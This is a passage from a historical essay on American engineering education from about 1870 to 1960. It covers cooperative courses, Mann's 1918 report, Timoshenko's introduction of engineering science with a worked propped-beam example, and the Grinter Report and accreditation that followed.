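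The exercises also spread well beyond engineering. Lerman describes in *Training Children, Imagining Industrial Adulthoods* how professors devised "manual training" for future engineers and draftsmen, and schools then gave the same name to lessons for much younger children. High school boys designed machines, made working drawings and built working models. Elementary pupils, whom schools expected to leave for work at 14, mostly practiced following instructions by copying the teacher's model or threading yarn through holes in a card.

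Shop exercises were losing their purpose in engineering colleges. In the 1870s, a young engineer who could run machine tools had an advantage in getting his first job. By 1918, Mann reported, colleges were seriously debating whether to abolish their shop courses.

### Sending students out to work

Herman Schneider had worked his way through Lehigh University in Pennsylvania and believed that the jobs had helped him as an engineer. When he checked what had become of other people who had studied there, he found that most of the early high achievers had also held industrial jobs as students, or had interrupted their studies to take one. Thomas Akins of Georgia Tech tells this story in the National Academy of Engineering's *Educating the Engineer of 2020* (2005). The records do not prove that the jobs helped, since energetic students may have been more likely both to find work and to do well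 afterwards.

Schneider first took his plan to a group of companies that were thinking of founding a technical school in Pittsburgh. They dropped the project when Andrew Carnegie founded his own school there. Schneider moved to the University of Cincinnati in 1903, and in September 1906 (some accounts say 1907) he started a cooperative course with 27 students: 12 in mechanical engineering, 12 in electrical and three in chemical.

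Half the students in the course worked in local companies for ordinary pay while the other half attended classes. The two groups swapped every week at first, and every two weeks by the time of Mann's report. The university had to approve each job and how long a student stayed in it, so that an employer could not keep him on one machine for a year. A civil engineering student might begin with a pick and shovel in a gang repairing railway track. If he chose railway work, he went on to switches and signals, then bridges, and eventually to calculating how much earth a new line would require.

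Schneider still had to stop routine work from wasting the students' time. A student starting a job received a sheet of 50 to 200 questions about it, along with places to look for the answers. A staff member called a coordinator visited him at work and later led a class where he had to discuss those questions. A boy who drilled the same hole all week might have to explain why the drill ran at that speed. The old shops had left apprentices to think of such questions themselves.

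Professors at Cincinnati also had to pay attention to one another's subjects. A pass in any course didn't become final until the student graduated, so if he couldn't use calculus when designing a machine, the professor of machine design could send him back to the mathematics department.

The arrangement was cheap for the university. Mann put the cost at about $130 per student per year, compared with at least $250 at other schools of equal grade and $600 or more at some rich ones. Employers supplied the machinery, and the same classrooms could serve twice as many students. The course took five years instead of four, but the total was still only about $650 per student, compared with at least $1,000 for four years at the other schools of equal grade. Students' wages covered part of their living expenses, which allowed some to attend who otherwise could not have afforded college.

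Mann was less careful about what students learned. Cincinnati's students had 27 months of university teaching, compared with about 36 elsewhere. He declared that its graduates "unquestionably" had as much theory as those of other first-class schools, because practical work made the theory easier to understand. That may be true, but he offered no test results. Other colleges had scoffed that the course would produce "boiler makers", and Mann conceded that the graduates were still too young to show whether it had.

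Northeastern University started a cooperative course in 1909, Pittsburgh in 1910, Detroit in 1911 and Georgia Tech in 1912. Location was one limit on the idea's spread. About a hundred companies in and around Cincinnati took part, and Mann accepted that universities in rural places, such as Cornell and Illinois, would need another arrangement. Akins adds that employers, trade unions and professors all resisted at various times, and that recessions and wars caused further trouble.

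Georgia Tech took up the cooperative course while it was moving away from shop training on campus. According to Invention & Technology's *Shop-Based*, the college turned mechanical engineering from a shop-based vocational programme into a professional one based on analysis between 1888 and the mid-1920s. John Saylor Coon, a founding member of ASME, led the change and kept some practical experience in the curriculum. The cooperative course probably made the change easier, since employers could now provide some of the practice that students had been getting in the college shop.

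Cooperative education later grew far beyond engineering, with federal help. By the late 1980s federal grants averaged about $15 million a year, and in 1989 about 250,000 students were taking part in more than 1,000 programmes. Many of these programmes closed when the funding ended. Engineering held up better, with 34,089 cooperative students in 1989, including those in engineering technology, and 34,136 in 2004, though the number fluctuated in between.

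Akins offers several guesses about why the number did not grow. Students could take an internship without committing to a longer programme, and they had more financial aid, so they needed the wages less. Some professors still considered cooperative courses blue-collar. Students also worried about graduating late, and cooperative students at Georgia Tech did take about six months longer, though they paid for fewer terms of classes.

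### Finishing the job at General Electric

Most graduates got their first long spell of practical work from an employer. Several large corporations put new engineers through a one- or two-year course before giving them engineering jobs. General Electric's was known as the test course, because graduates spent much of it testing electrical equipment before the company shipped it. Cincinnati's graduates could go straight into engineering jobs without such a course. Mann took this as a sign that corporations were making up for what other colleges had neglected.

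The employer paid for the training and in return could observe each recruit at length. At Westinghouse, another electrical manufacturer, graduates did many kinds of jobs, and every foreman they worked under rated them on 18 qualities, from physique and tact to originality and common sense. The companies' records allowed a rough test of the old shop owners' claim that real jobs show who can be an engineer.

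The psychologist Edward Thorndike compared the college grades of 168 General Electric recruits from the class of 1913 with their foremen's ratings and found very little relation between them. The grades themselves were consistent, since students who did well in their final year had usually done well throughout college. The result is limited evidence against the colleges, because the company had hired only some of the graduates, and comparisons within a selected group tend to understate how much grades matter.

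The ratings may also have been poor. Thorndike studied 40 recruits at Westinghouse, whom the foremen and two officers in the education department ranked separately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, the rankings by two halves of the foremen agreed at 0.48. The foremen and the officers agreed at only 0.24, after watching the same men for about nine months. So an engineer's ability was not obvious to everyone who watched him work.

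Thorndike also gave the recruits eight hours of written and practical tests. Their scores correlated at 0.24 with the foremen's ranking and at 0.37 with the education officers'. Mann concluded that a day of testing might be as useful as months of observation, relying mainly on a much higher correlation, 0.71, between the test scores and a combined ranking. But the combined ranking included the test scores themselves, which raised the correlation.

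### Mann's diagnosis

Mann thought the colleges taught things in the wrong order. Under Rensselaer's French plan, which the other engineering schools had followed, students learned mathematics and science before their applications. First-year students in 1918 still spent nearly all their time on subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, English, foreign languages and drawing, and many saw little engineering before their third year.

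Mann thought the laboratories didn't help much, because students usually confirmed something the professor already knew. A typical exercise was to measure the efficiency of an electric motor. Mann wanted to ask which of three motors was the best for its price, which nobody could answer without doing the experiment and thinking about cost. In physics, about a third of the experiments MIT had introduced in 1869 were still in use, and students had found they could improve their marks by saving the results from earlier years.

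Mann would have had students start with a machine, such as a dynamo. They would run it, repair it when it broke down, and work out the physical principles behind its behavior. Industrial work would begin in the first year and supply problems for the mathematics and science classes. Mann still wanted mathematics and science taught systematically, but he wanted students to know what the theory was for while they were learning it.

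His most striking evidence was the number of students who left. Fewer than 40% of first-year students finished on time. Nearly half of the losses came in the first year and about a quarter in the second, before most students had tried any engineering. One school had dismissed several engineering students in their first year because they failed German. Even among those who graduated on time, about half had low grades in physics, calculus and mechanics.

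The committee overstated Mann's finding when it wrote in the report's introduction that 60% of students failed to graduate. Mann treated as graduates only students who went straight through in four years, so he counted anyone who took five as a loss. The schools kept no records of why students left, and Mann acknowledged that health, money and family could all be factors. At MIT, first-year losses fell sharply after the institute appointed a dean to advise new students, although the order of subjects stayed the same.

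Cincinnati's grades give his remedy little support either. At most schools, average grades dipped in the middle years, and Mann blamed physics, calculus and mechanics. If students found these subjects hard mainly because they lacked practical experience, the dip should have been smaller at Cincinnati. The average there fell from 77.4 in the first year to 74.9 in the third, slightly more than the average for all the schools. But Mann had figures for only 19 Cincinnati students, and professors there may have marked more strictly.

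Employers were also split. Of 120 companies that answered Mann's question, 60 preferred engineering graduates to men trained mainly by experience, 40 did not, and 20 had no preference. Mann blamed much of the reluctance on the neglect of shopwork, but he did not think the colleges had been careless, because they were responding to practising engineers. These engineers unanimously wanted colleges to emphasise the fundamentals of engineering science, and then complained that graduates could not apply them.

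## What could engineering science do that practical training could not?

Physicists look for laws that hold everywhere. Hooke's law states that a piece of steel stretches in proportion to the pull on it, up to a limit, but a designer can't size a floor beam from that alone. An engineering science starts from such laws and adds simplifying assumptions that suit one class of objects, so that designers can calculate the numbers they need. Beam theory assumes that a beam is long compared with its depth, that it bends only slightly, and that any flat slice across it stays flat. These assumptions are not exactly true, and the errors matter for short, deep beams. Elishakoff (2019), in *Stepan Prokofievich Timoshenko and America*, traces the best-known correction to a 1916 book by the engineer Stephen Timoshenko, who had worked it out with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest.

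A shop rule also gives a number, and faster than theory does. A carpenter who knows how deep a joist to use for a twelve-foot room doesn't need a theory of bending. But the carpenter's rule, like the boiler shop's rule about quarter-inch plate, doesn't specify the conditions under which it fails.

Engineers often combined science and practice. Slocum (1914), in *Resistance of Materials for Beginners in Engineering*, gives "factors of safety", the numbers by which a designer divides a material's strength to allow for what the calculation leaves out. For structural steel, the factor is 4 in a building, 6 in a bridge and 10 in a machine whose load keeps reversing. Students calculated the stress from theory but took the factor largely on trust.

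### A beam with one support too many

Suppose a wall grips one end of a four-metre concrete beam so firmly that that end cannot turn, and a prop holds up the other. The beam carries 10 kilonewtons (kN) per metre, or 40 kN in all, about the weight of four tonnes. A builder wants to know how much of this load the prop carries and where the beam is most likely to crack.

There are three unknowns: the wall's upward push V, the prop's upward push R, and the turning effect M with which the wall holds the beam level. A turning effect is a force times its distance from a point, here measured in kN·m, and inside a beam engineers call it a bending moment. The forces must balance, and so must the turning effects about the wall:

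V + R = 40

M + 4R = 80

The 80 is the 40 kN load multiplied by its average distance from the wall, two metres. But two equations cannot determine three unknowns. A prop force of 10, 15 or 20 kN would satisfy both equations, so balancing forces cannot show which is correct.

The missing equation comes from the beam's shape. If the prop does not move, neither does the end of the beam resting on it.

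1. Take the prop away. Beam theory says the free end sags by wL⁴/8EI. Here w is the load per metre, L is the length and EI is the bending stiffness, which combines the stiffness of the material (E) with the resistance that the shape of the cross-section provides (I).
2. Now ignore the load and push up on the end with a force R. The end rises by RL³/3EI.
3. The rise must cancel the sag, so R = 3wL/8, which is 15 kN.
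4. The wall therefore pushes up with 25 kN, and the bending moment there is 80 − (4 × 15) = 20 kN·m.

The stiffness EI cancels out in the third step. As long as the prop doesn't move, it carries 15 kN whether the beam is concrete, timber or steel.

A builder who knew only simple beams might treat this one as resting freely on a support at each end. Each support would then carry 20 kN. The builder would get the correct size for the largest bending moment, wL²/8 or 20 kN·m, but would wrongly place it in the middle of the beam.

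This matters because concrete is weak when stretched, so builders put steel bars where it will stretch. The beam's underside stretches in the middle, where it sags, and its top stretches at the wall, where it bends the other way. A beam with bars only along the bottom will probably crack across the top, next to the wall. It may not fall, because the cracked end can turn more freely and the beam then behaves more like the simple one the builder had in mind. A good many rough rules probably stayed in use because of this kind of luck.

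If the prop sinks 5 mm and EI is 8,000 kN·m², the prop force falls to 13.125 kN. Without the prop, the end would sag 40 mm, so the prop now has to lift it only 35 mm, and each kilonewton lifts it about 2.67 mm. The wall carries more of the load, and the moment there rises from 20 to 27.5 kN·m. The moment increases by more than a third under the same load, because of a movement that few people would notice.

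| Support at the far end | Prop force (kN) | Moment at the wall (kN·m) | Largest moment along the span (kN·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prop, with the wall end wrongly assumed free to turn | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Prop that stays put | 15 | 20 | 11.25 |
| Prop that sinks 5 mm | 13.125 | 27.5 | 8.6 |
| No prop | 0 | 80 | None |

A practical builder worried about the prop might order a stiffer beam. If the stiffness doubles and the prop still sinks 5 mm, the moment at the wall rises to 35 kN·m, because a stiffer beam bends less readily to follow its support. A stiffer beam is usually stronger too, so it may still be the better choice. But it would be slow and expensive to discover by trial and error that stiffening the beam can increase both the moment and the beam's strength to resist it.

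An engineer can use beam theory to calculate the effect of a 5 mm settlement, but not to predict whether the prop will settle. That depends on the soil, the groundwater and how well the workers prepared the footing, and a foreman who has dug on that street may be the best judge. The engineer Karl Terzaghi, who taught at MIT from 1925 to 1929 and later at Harvard, helped to develop soil mechanics, which made part of this question calculable. Engineers still needed soil samples from the site.

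### Broken shafts and electric locomotives

Timoshenko did more than anyone else to bring this kind of analysis into American engineering. He came from a village in Ukraine, trained in St Petersburg to build railways, and spent his summers in Germany with professors who were bringing mathematics and engineering closer together. He held a chair in Kiev until 1911, when the government dismissed him and two other deans because their institute had admitted more Jewish students than the quota allowed. After the Revolution he taught in Zagreb, and in 1922 he moved to Philadelphia to work for a small company that fixed vibration problems in machines. He wrote to the well-known American engineering schools asking for a job, but none answered, according to *Stephen P. Timoshenko*, a memoir by a younger colleague (Soderberg, 1982). Westinghouse hired him in 1923.

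One of his first problems there concerned motors whose main shafts kept breaking, as he recounts in *As I Remember* (2002), a set of extracts from his autobiography. L. S. Jacobsen, a young engineer in the motor division, had checked the shafts with the usual formulas for bending and twisting and found the stresses below the allowable limit. The broken shafts he brought had all failed where the diameter changed abruptly, with a sharp inside corner between the thick and thin parts.

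Timoshenko saw that stress was concentrating at the corner. As the shaft turned, the stress there reversed repeatedly until the metal failed from fatigue. The fix was a fillet, a rounded inside corner. An experienced machinist might well have suggested one, but Jacobsen needed to know how large to make it for each shaft. No formula existed for this, only a differential equation that nobody had solved conveniently.

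Jacobsen then noticed that the same equation described an electric current flowing through a metal plate that followed the outline of the shaft and varied in thickness with the cube of the distance from the centre line. By measuring the drop in voltage around the fillet, Jacobsen could work out the stress at the corner of a shaft without breaking more shafts. The measurements became a table of maximum stresses for different ratios of fillet radius to shaft diameter, which other designers could use and which later went into many textbooks.

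When the Pennsylvania Railroad began to electrify its lines, it brought Westinghouse a problem that past practice could not solve. Builders of steam locomotives had sized their parts through about a century of trial and error, but electric locomotives pressed on the track differently. The steam builders could not work out the answer, so Westinghouse had to study the strength of the track as well as design the locomotives. Timoshenko planned the research from papers he had written in Russia. Such work treats a rail as a very long beam on a springy bed, which pushes back harder the further the rail sinks into it. The company then tested the results in its laboratory and on several railroads.

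The case for engineering science over practical training is strongest when a machine is new and a failure might derail a train. A shop could improve a familiar machine a little at a time and learn from each failure, but it had much less experience to draw on in these cases.

Calculation could also go badly wrong. At Westinghouse, a large rotor, the spinning part of a power-station machine, shook violently during factory tests because it was running at its critical speed, at which a rotating part vibrates most strongly. The designers had calculated a higher critical speed because they assumed that the rotor was a single piece of metal. It was actually several disks bolted together, as anyone who had helped assemble it would have known.

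### From the company to the colleges

Westinghouse was teaching engineering science to its young engineers before most colleges were. It ran daily lectures on company time, and later evening courses at a staff club. Soderberg, who attended, kept notebooks from Timoshenko's courses on elasticity, the theory of how solid bodies deform under load. He says this revival of engineering science began before Timoshenko arrived and also included electrical theory and modern physics.

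The recruits' education dismayed Timoshenko. Most had never measured the elastic properties of a material in a testing machine. Nobody had taught them the newer ways to calculate how far a beam bends, or how to analyze structures like the propped beam, which have too many supports for the balance of forces alone to determine the load on each. Seely quotes his complaint about "the complete divorce of strength-of-materials theory from experimental research". Timoshenko gave these graduates a course he had taught to second-year students in Russia.

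American colleges knew more than this suggests. Slocum's beginners' textbook covers the uniformly loaded beam fixed at one end and the effect of supports that settle unequally, so the methods were in print in the United States by 1914. Slocum taught at the University of Cincinnati, home of the cooperative course. But Slocum wrote that the average engineering graduate, and even the practising engineer, could not readily apply the principle of moments, the rule behind the second equation for the propped beam. Many students had probably met the theory without learning to use it.

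Timoshenko moved to the University of Michigan in 1927. He started a weekly seminar for people from pure and applied science, and in 1929 a summer school in mechanics, which ran into the mid-1930s. Guests at the summer school included Ludwig Prandtl from Göttingen and Richard Southwell from England. Those who came to hear them were often young college teachers, who could then teach the material to their own students. Stanford University's *Time at University of Michigan* lists 29 doctoral students from these years, several of whom became professors or co-wrote textbooks with him. He moved to Stanford in 1936 and retired in 1944.

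Timoshenko's textbooks reached far more people than his lectures did. In the United States he published books on vibration, strength of materials, elasticity, and plates and shells, many of them based on his earlier Russian ones. He began each subject with the simplest case and added difficulties gradually. According to Missouri S&T's short biography, *Stephen P. Timoshenko*, he wrote twelve textbooks, some of which went through five editions. Soderberg thought that Timoshenko's influence in America came less from original discoveries than from his teaching and his skill in adapting pieces of exact theory to problems too hard to solve exactly. For example, the theory of a beam on a springy bed helped with highly stressed joints in machines as well as with rails.

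Timoshenko believed that his early work on the railway had been a large part of his education, and he did not want mathematics to replace practice. Elishakoff quotes his regret that American students had no such opportunities. His claim was too sweeping, since Cincinnati and other colleges had been sending students into industry for years. He also thought students learned little from a laboratory if nobody explained what they were seeing. Left alone, they would stretch a steel bar until it broke, write down the results and finish in half an hour. He wanted a two-hour lecture to go with the test. Mann had also complained about college laboratories, but he wanted students to face questions whose answers they did not know.

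Theodore von Kármán, a Hungarian engineer, brought the same approach to aircraft. The physicists who built up the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) wanted engineering there to grow out of physics and chemistry, and von Kármán joined them around 1930. He introduced American engineers to Prandtl's theory of the boundary layer. Air touching a wing sticks to the surface, while air a short distance away moves at nearly full speed. Nearly all the friction occurs in the thin layer between. An engineer can therefore study that layer separately to estimate the drag and treat the rest of the flow as frictionless, which makes the mathematics much easier. Designers could test a wing in a wind tunnel without the theory, but it helped them understand why one shape did better than another and decide what to try next. According to Seely, von Kármán trained a generation of aeronautical engineers.

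Harald Westergaard, a Dane, came to the University of Illinois as a graduate student in 1914 and stayed to teach. In the 1920s he developed a theory of concrete road slabs for the federal Bureau of Public Roads. It treats the slab as a thin plate on springy ground, much as Timoshenko treated a rail, and gives the stress when a wheel stands in the middle of the slab, at its edge or on a corner. Highway engineers could then relate a slab's thickness to the weight of the trucks and the firmness of the ground. For the Bureau of Reclamation in the 1930s, he calculated stresses in large dams, which are particularly unsuited to design by trial and error. Westergaard also taught at Timoshenko's summer school, and in 1937 he became dean of engineering at Harvard.

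In *The other re-engineering of engineering education, 1900-1965*, Seely (1999) credits these three men with preparing the ground for what the colleges did after 1945, which seems about right. By 1930 only Caltech had fully adopted their approach. MIT tried to follow during the 1930s under a new president, the physicist Karl Compton. At most other colleges, the use of the new methods depended on whether one of the Europeans, or one of their students, happened to be on the staff.

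### Why most colleges changed slowly

Many students could not follow the mathematics. At Michigan, Timoshenko found that the mechanics professors set only exam problems with numerical answers, apparently because their students found algebra too hard. An algebraic formula would have covered every beam of the same kind rather than just one. The colleges also had to spend time on history and English composition, which European students had studied at school. Students usually could not start strength of materials until the third of their four years, after calculus. Slocum rewrote the subject without calculus so that they could start it earlier.

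Professors had little time to learn the new methods. Seely found that the colleges had developed with staff who taught nearly full-time and did little research. Colleges expected these teachers to have worked as engineers, and many spent their summers on jobs for companies or government agencies. They knew a lot about current practice but had learned theory under the old curriculum. A summer school suited them because it did not clash with their classes.

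Some thought the new theory was a waste of time. George Swain, a well-known professor of engineering at Harvard, had written in 1910 that an engineer's job was "not to be a savant, but a practical man". When Timoshenko gave a paper on stress concentration at a convention in Milwaukee in 1925, Swain dismissed the research as a fantasy with no practical use. Yet the paper dealt with round holes, among other things, and any engineer who drills holes in steel can use the result. In a wide plate under tension, the stress at the edge of a small round hole is three times the average. Timoshenko recalls that his scathing reply to Swain won thunderous applause. He isn't an impartial witness, but the broken motor shafts were evidence for his view.

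Employers were the other obstacle, because they wanted graduates who could start useful work immediately. But they did not all agree. Seely quotes an engineer who told a survey in the 1920s that colleges should drop "all so-called practical work" as far as possible and concentrate on mechanics, physics and chemistry. Professors did not simply do what companies told them, either. Akera (2017), in *Setting the Standards for Engineering Education*, refers to a group of educators between the 1900s and the 1920s who insisted that engineering knowledge did not always coincide with corporate interests. Companies that wanted advanced theory could teach it themselves, as Westinghouse did, which probably took some pressure off the colleges.

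### The Wickenden study

The engineering colleges had a good chance to reconsider all this between 1923 and 1929, when the Society for the Promotion of Engineering Education studied itself and its members' work. William Wickenden, who directed the study, had taught at Wisconsin and MIT and was an assistant vice-president of the telephone company AT&T. About 700 teachers at 150 schools took part. The published reports ran to 1,300 pages and were not complete until 1934.

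The investigators judged that about a third of the colleges giving engineering degrees fell below a satisfactory standard, and they complained that nobody had ever thought out technical education as a whole. Time reported Wickenden's estimate that no more than 40% of the men who entered engineering schools graduated, which he blamed on poor preparation in high school. Mann had reported a similar figure in 1918 for students who finished on time, but had put much of the blame on the colleges' own first two years.

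According to Downey, the study considered several large changes and recommended none of them. These were lengthening the degree to five years, putting a liberal arts course before the engineering course, dividing programmes into levels, and organising programmes around the jobs that engineers did in industry. A fifth year would have made room for more mathematics and mechanics, but it would have cost students another year's wages. Wickenden admitted that the study had found "No big transforming idea".

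Downey explains this by the politics of the 1920s, when Americans distrusted central direction and looked to private companies for progress. The way the study was set up offers a simpler explanation. The society had no power over the colleges, which would cooperate only if they kept their independence. Wickenden wanted them to work together without any group dictating to the others, which ruled out most of the bigger proposals. The study also judged engineering courses largely by how well they met the needs of industry. Industry was hiring the graduates, so the investigators could conclude that the colleges were roughly on course.

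Two practical results did follow. The society started its own summer schools, separate from Timoshenko's, to improve teaching at the weaker colleges. The study also supported accreditation, the outside approval of degree programmes, by a new body called the Engineers' Council for Professional Development (ECPD). Because the council could refuse to approve a degree, it could also decide what the degree had to contain. Accreditation seemed a modest step in the 1930s, but the council used this power after the war, when physicists' wartime success and federal research money had changed what the colleges wanted.

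## What did the Grinter Report ask for, and what did the colleges do?

During the Second World War, physicists held many of the leading posts in the laboratories that developed radar and the atomic bomb, and they got most of the credit afterwards. Engineers often reported to scientists on projects that were really engineering. This continued on the big research projects of the late 1940s, and some engineering deans began to ask whether their colleges had kept up with science. Seely attributes the reforms that followed partly to "physics envy".

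Frederick Terman, head of Stanford's engineering school, was determined that engineers would not take second place again. He added more science and mathematics to the curriculum and started research programmes that crossed departmental boundaries, which he could not have done without federal money. He also wanted more engineers with doctorates. *The Big Ferment in Engineering Education* (Allison, 1964), a journalist's survey of the field, quotes him explaining that he had seen more than one project fail because the people on it could not find answers fast enough.

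Gordon Brown, who headed electrical engineering at MIT in the early 1950s, broke more sharply with the old course, which had taught students to design power plants and direct-current machinery. He replaced much of this with science because he wanted an engineering student to gain "essentially the same mastery of the basic sciences" as a future scientist. He also wanted undergraduates to learn from professors whose research kept their teaching up to date. For a while it looked as if the power engineers in the American Institute of Electrical Engineers might refuse to accredit the new course. They eventually agreed to it, but Allison wondered whether a less powerful college could have persuaded them.

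Other colleges began with small programmes reserved for their brightest students. Illinois started a degree in engineering physics in the early 1940s, and Cornell and Stanford started programmes in engineering science in 1946. Nobody had yet decided that every engineer should have this kind of education.

### Hollister's committee

Solomon Cady Hollister, the dean of engineering at Cornell, chaired the education committee of ECPD, the accrediting council. In 1951 he also became president of the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE), the renamed society that had run the Wickenden study. He requested a new study of engineering education as committee chairman, then agreed to the request as ASEE president. In May 1952 he appointed a committee under Linton Grinter, the dean of the graduate school at the University of Florida.

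The committee set out to learn why "the basic pattern of engineering education", a phrase Downey quotes, had not changed in forty years. It issued a preliminary report in October 1953, an interim report in June 1954 and a final report in June 1955. Colleges commented on the preliminary report, and both colleges and companies commented on the interim report.

Mann and Wickenden could only advise the colleges, whereas ECPD could refuse to approve a degree. Until the 1950s its inspectors worked mostly from qualitative guidelines. The main exception came from a 1944 report by the same society, which said that engineering students should spend 20% of their course on the humanities and social studies. In December 1952, ECPD's representatives told Grinter's committee they were willing to consider more numbers like this one, so the committee had good reason to expect its fractions to become rules.

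### What the final report recommended

The committee recommended that about a quarter of the degree go to mathematics and basic science, about a quarter to engineering science, and about a quarter to engineering analysis, design and systems. Humanities and social studies would get about a fifth, as in 1944, and electives about a tenth. These fractions add up to 105%, so a college could not have followed all of them exactly.

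The committee named six engineering sciences, and a household refrigerator involves all of them:

- Mechanics of solids: will the shelf bend under ten bottles of milk?
- Fluid mechanics: how much pressure does the coolant lose on its way through the tubing?
- Thermodynamics: what is the least work that can move a given amount of heat out of the cabinet?
- Transfer and rate mechanisms: how fast does heat leak back in through the walls?
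- Electrical theory: how much current does the motor draw when it starts?
- Nature and properties of materials: why does the door seal stiffen and crack after some years in the cold?

Suppose the cabinet is 160 cm tall and 60 cm square on the outside, with foam walls 5 cm thick. If it is 2°C inside and 27°C in the kitchen, about 50 watts of heat will leak in. By the laws of thermodynamics, pumping this heat out takes at least 4.5 watts of power, and a real machine will need several times as much. Making the walls 10 cm thick cuts the leak to about 22 watts, but if the outside stays the same size, the cabinet loses 40% of its storage space.

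A student who knows the engineering sciences can calculate all of these numbers, but he can't tell from them whether a family would give up that much shelf space for a smaller electricity bill, or how the thicker walls would affect the price. Those are design questions. *Grinter Got it Right* (Robinson and Faulkner, 2025) quotes the committee's view that training in economic design was "the most distinctive feature of engineering curricula". The committee wanted some of this training in every semester of the last two years, and earlier where possible. It recommended teaching design through cases, since a real problem seldom fits inside one subject.

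The committee's advice on laboratories was close to Mann's in 1918. It doubted the value of a fixed set of "stereotyped experiments" and preferred a smaller number of problems that students worked out for themselves with a teacher's guidance. It also said colleges need not teach each engineering science as a separate course. Robinson and Faulkner count at least seven places where the report calls for experimentation with the curriculum.

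On practical training, though, the committee took the side of science. It told colleges to look hard at their shop courses, and it held that people learn the art of engineering better in the field than in college. Its reasoning went like this:

1. Engineering practice changes from year to year.
2. A professor's knowledge of practice soon goes out of date, so part of what he teaches is already obsolete.
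3. Mathematics, basic science and engineering science change much less. The committee called them a "solid, unshifting foundation".
4. So a college should spend its limited time mainly on the foundation and leave current practice to employers.

R. T. Crane, the manufacturer who opposed engineering schools, would have accepted the first two steps, but he thought people could learn the theory at work too.

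Good evidence supported the second step. Paul Chenea of Purdue, whom Allison interviewed, said that design courses that copied industry were five to ten years behind it. Many of the designers they copied had left college 15 to 25 years earlier, so he put the full gap at 20 to 35 years.

The third step is weaker. An engineering professor told Allison that he could not teach the same thermodynamics course two years running because the field was moving too fast. The laws of thermodynamics had not changed, but the parts engineers needed had. Some practical knowledge also lasts. An engineer who has learned to ask how a part will be made, or who will repair it, can use that habit on machines that did not exist when he was a student.

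The fourth step depends on employers being willing to teach. Large companies had done this for decades, through schemes such as General Electric's test course. Robinson and Faulkner point out that employers tend to ask for more ready-made skills when jobs are scarce, so the committee's plan may have suited the fast-growing economy of 1955 better than it suited later ones.

The report also changed the idea of a good teacher. Colleges had traditionally wanted professors who had practised as engineers. The committee treated a doctorate as evidence that a young teacher was qualified, although it also wanted colleges to value teaching and keep teaching loads reasonable.

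### The two curricula of 1953

Some later accounts say that the Grinter Report recommended two tiers of engineering degree. That is true only of the preliminary report of 1953.

The idea began with ECPD, which complained in 1952 that engineering had "no uniform professional objective" and ranked degree programmes from "professional" ones with a lot of science to "vocational" ones with little. Downey thinks ECPD was mainly worried about distinguishing engineers from technicians. By the mid-1950s, about a tenth of the country's 500,000 engineers belonged to trade unions, and many leaders of the profession probably did not see union membership as a sign of professional standing.

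In 1953, Grinter's committee proposed turning the distinction ECPD had drawn into two separate curricula. A "professional-scientific" curriculum would have prepared students for research and for industries based on new science, and a "professional-general" one would have prepared them for the rest of industry. The proposed split became known as "bifurcation".

Almost all the colleges disliked it. Those that expected to land in the general group probably objected because students and employers would have taken "general" to mean second-class. MIT was in no such danger, but according to Downey its faculty also objected, because they thought the scheme would excuse weaker colleges from teaching more science.

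In its final report, the committee recorded the "nearly universal" reaction against dividing the curriculum, gave way to it, and recommended one pattern for everybody. This made the report more demanding than the 1953 draft, which would have let a college that trained engineers for local factories keep a more practical course and still receive approval. After 1955, such a college had to meet the same standard in mathematics and science as MIT.

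A similar division between scientific and practical streams appeared anyway. As engineering colleges dropped practical courses, technical institutes took them up and extended their two-year technician programmes into four-year degrees in "engineering technology". The ordinary engineering degree of the late 1940s probably had more in common with these new degrees than with the engineering degrees of the 1970s, but graduates of the practical stream no longer received degrees in engineering.

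### What was the evidence worth?

Grinter's committee consulted widely for a committee of its kind. Committees at 122 colleges commented on the 1953 draft. Grinter (1957) told civil engineers that his committee had studied more than 200 reports in all, from colleges, engineering societies, companies and individuals.

The large number of replies shows that the final report had support, which helps explain why the colleges accepted it. The replies are much weaker evidence on whether science-based courses produced better engineers. They came from professors commenting on other professors' proposals, and no one compared graduates of the new courses at Cornell or Stanford with graduates of the older ones. Such a comparison would have been difficult because the new courses took only the best students.

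The committee also consulted a panel from seven large employers. The sample was small, but the committee chose companies that were mostly concerned with production and put no great weight on research, so they were the most likely to want the "general" curriculum. Their representatives rejected it, saying that engineers in sales, manufacturing, operations and maintenance needed a strong scientific background "just as much" as those in research.

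This is the best evidence in the report because it went against what the committee had proposed, but it has limits. The panel included no small firms. Large companies could spend a year or two showing a graduate how a factory worked, but a firm with three engineers usually could not. The representatives also gave their preferences, which may differ from how their plant managers hired. When Mann asked 120 companies in 1918, they disagreed with one another.

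The committee also passed on another complaint from employers, that engineers could not express themselves clearly, a problem that more technical courses would not solve.

### The missing half year

ECPD cited the ASEE study when it set uniform requirements for every engineering degree. In a four-year course, they compare with the report as follows:

| Part of the degree | Grinter Report | ECPD requirement |
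|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and basic science | About 1 year | 1 year |
| Engineering science | About 1 year | 1 year |
| Analysis, design and engineering systems | About 1 year | Half a year |
| Humanities and social studies | About 0.8 years | Half a year to 1 year |
| Electives | About 0.4 years | No set amount |

ECPD adopted the committee's figures for mathematics and science in full but halved its figure for analysis and design, to half a year. A college could fill a good part of that half year with analysis, which is much closer to engineering science than design is.

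The requirements were minimums. They took up three to three and a half years, which left the college half a year to a year for the student's own branch of engineering. A civil engineering department was free to spend all of this time on bridge design, but it also had to teach surveying, highways, water supply and the rest of civil engineering. A department was more likely to lose its accreditation for dropping a course in engineering science than for dropping one in design.

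John Whinnery, who chaired an engineering department in those years, later recalled that some inspectors expected to find a course for each of the six engineering sciences, although the committee had said this was unnecessary. He objected that four of the six dealt with mechanical phenomena and only one with electrical ones. The committee had also called its list incomplete and mentioned information theory as a possible addition, which would have been useful to electrical engineers.

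This probably happened because course lists were easier to check. An inspector with a few days at a college can look in the catalogue for a course called "Fluid Mechanics", but needs much longer to find out whether students in a machine design class are using what they know about fluids. The rules also applied to every kind of engineering degree ECPD accredited, including very specialised ones such as ceramic engineering and fuel technology, and a list of courses was at least something they could all be measured against.

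### Courses, professors and money

By the mid-1960s, according to Seely, engineering colleges across the country had curricula based on engineering science. Students usually took mathematics and basic science first, then the engineering sciences, and then courses that applied them to design. Mann had complained in 1918 that students spent too long on theory before they saw any engineering, and many students now had more theory to get through first.

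Purdue closed its summer surveying camp in 1960. Civil engineering students had practiced surveying there since 1914, much as Jervis had on the Erie Canal, though for a few weeks instead of several years. This was only one camp, but surveying had once been the part of the curriculum that nearly all engineering students shared, including electrical engineers.

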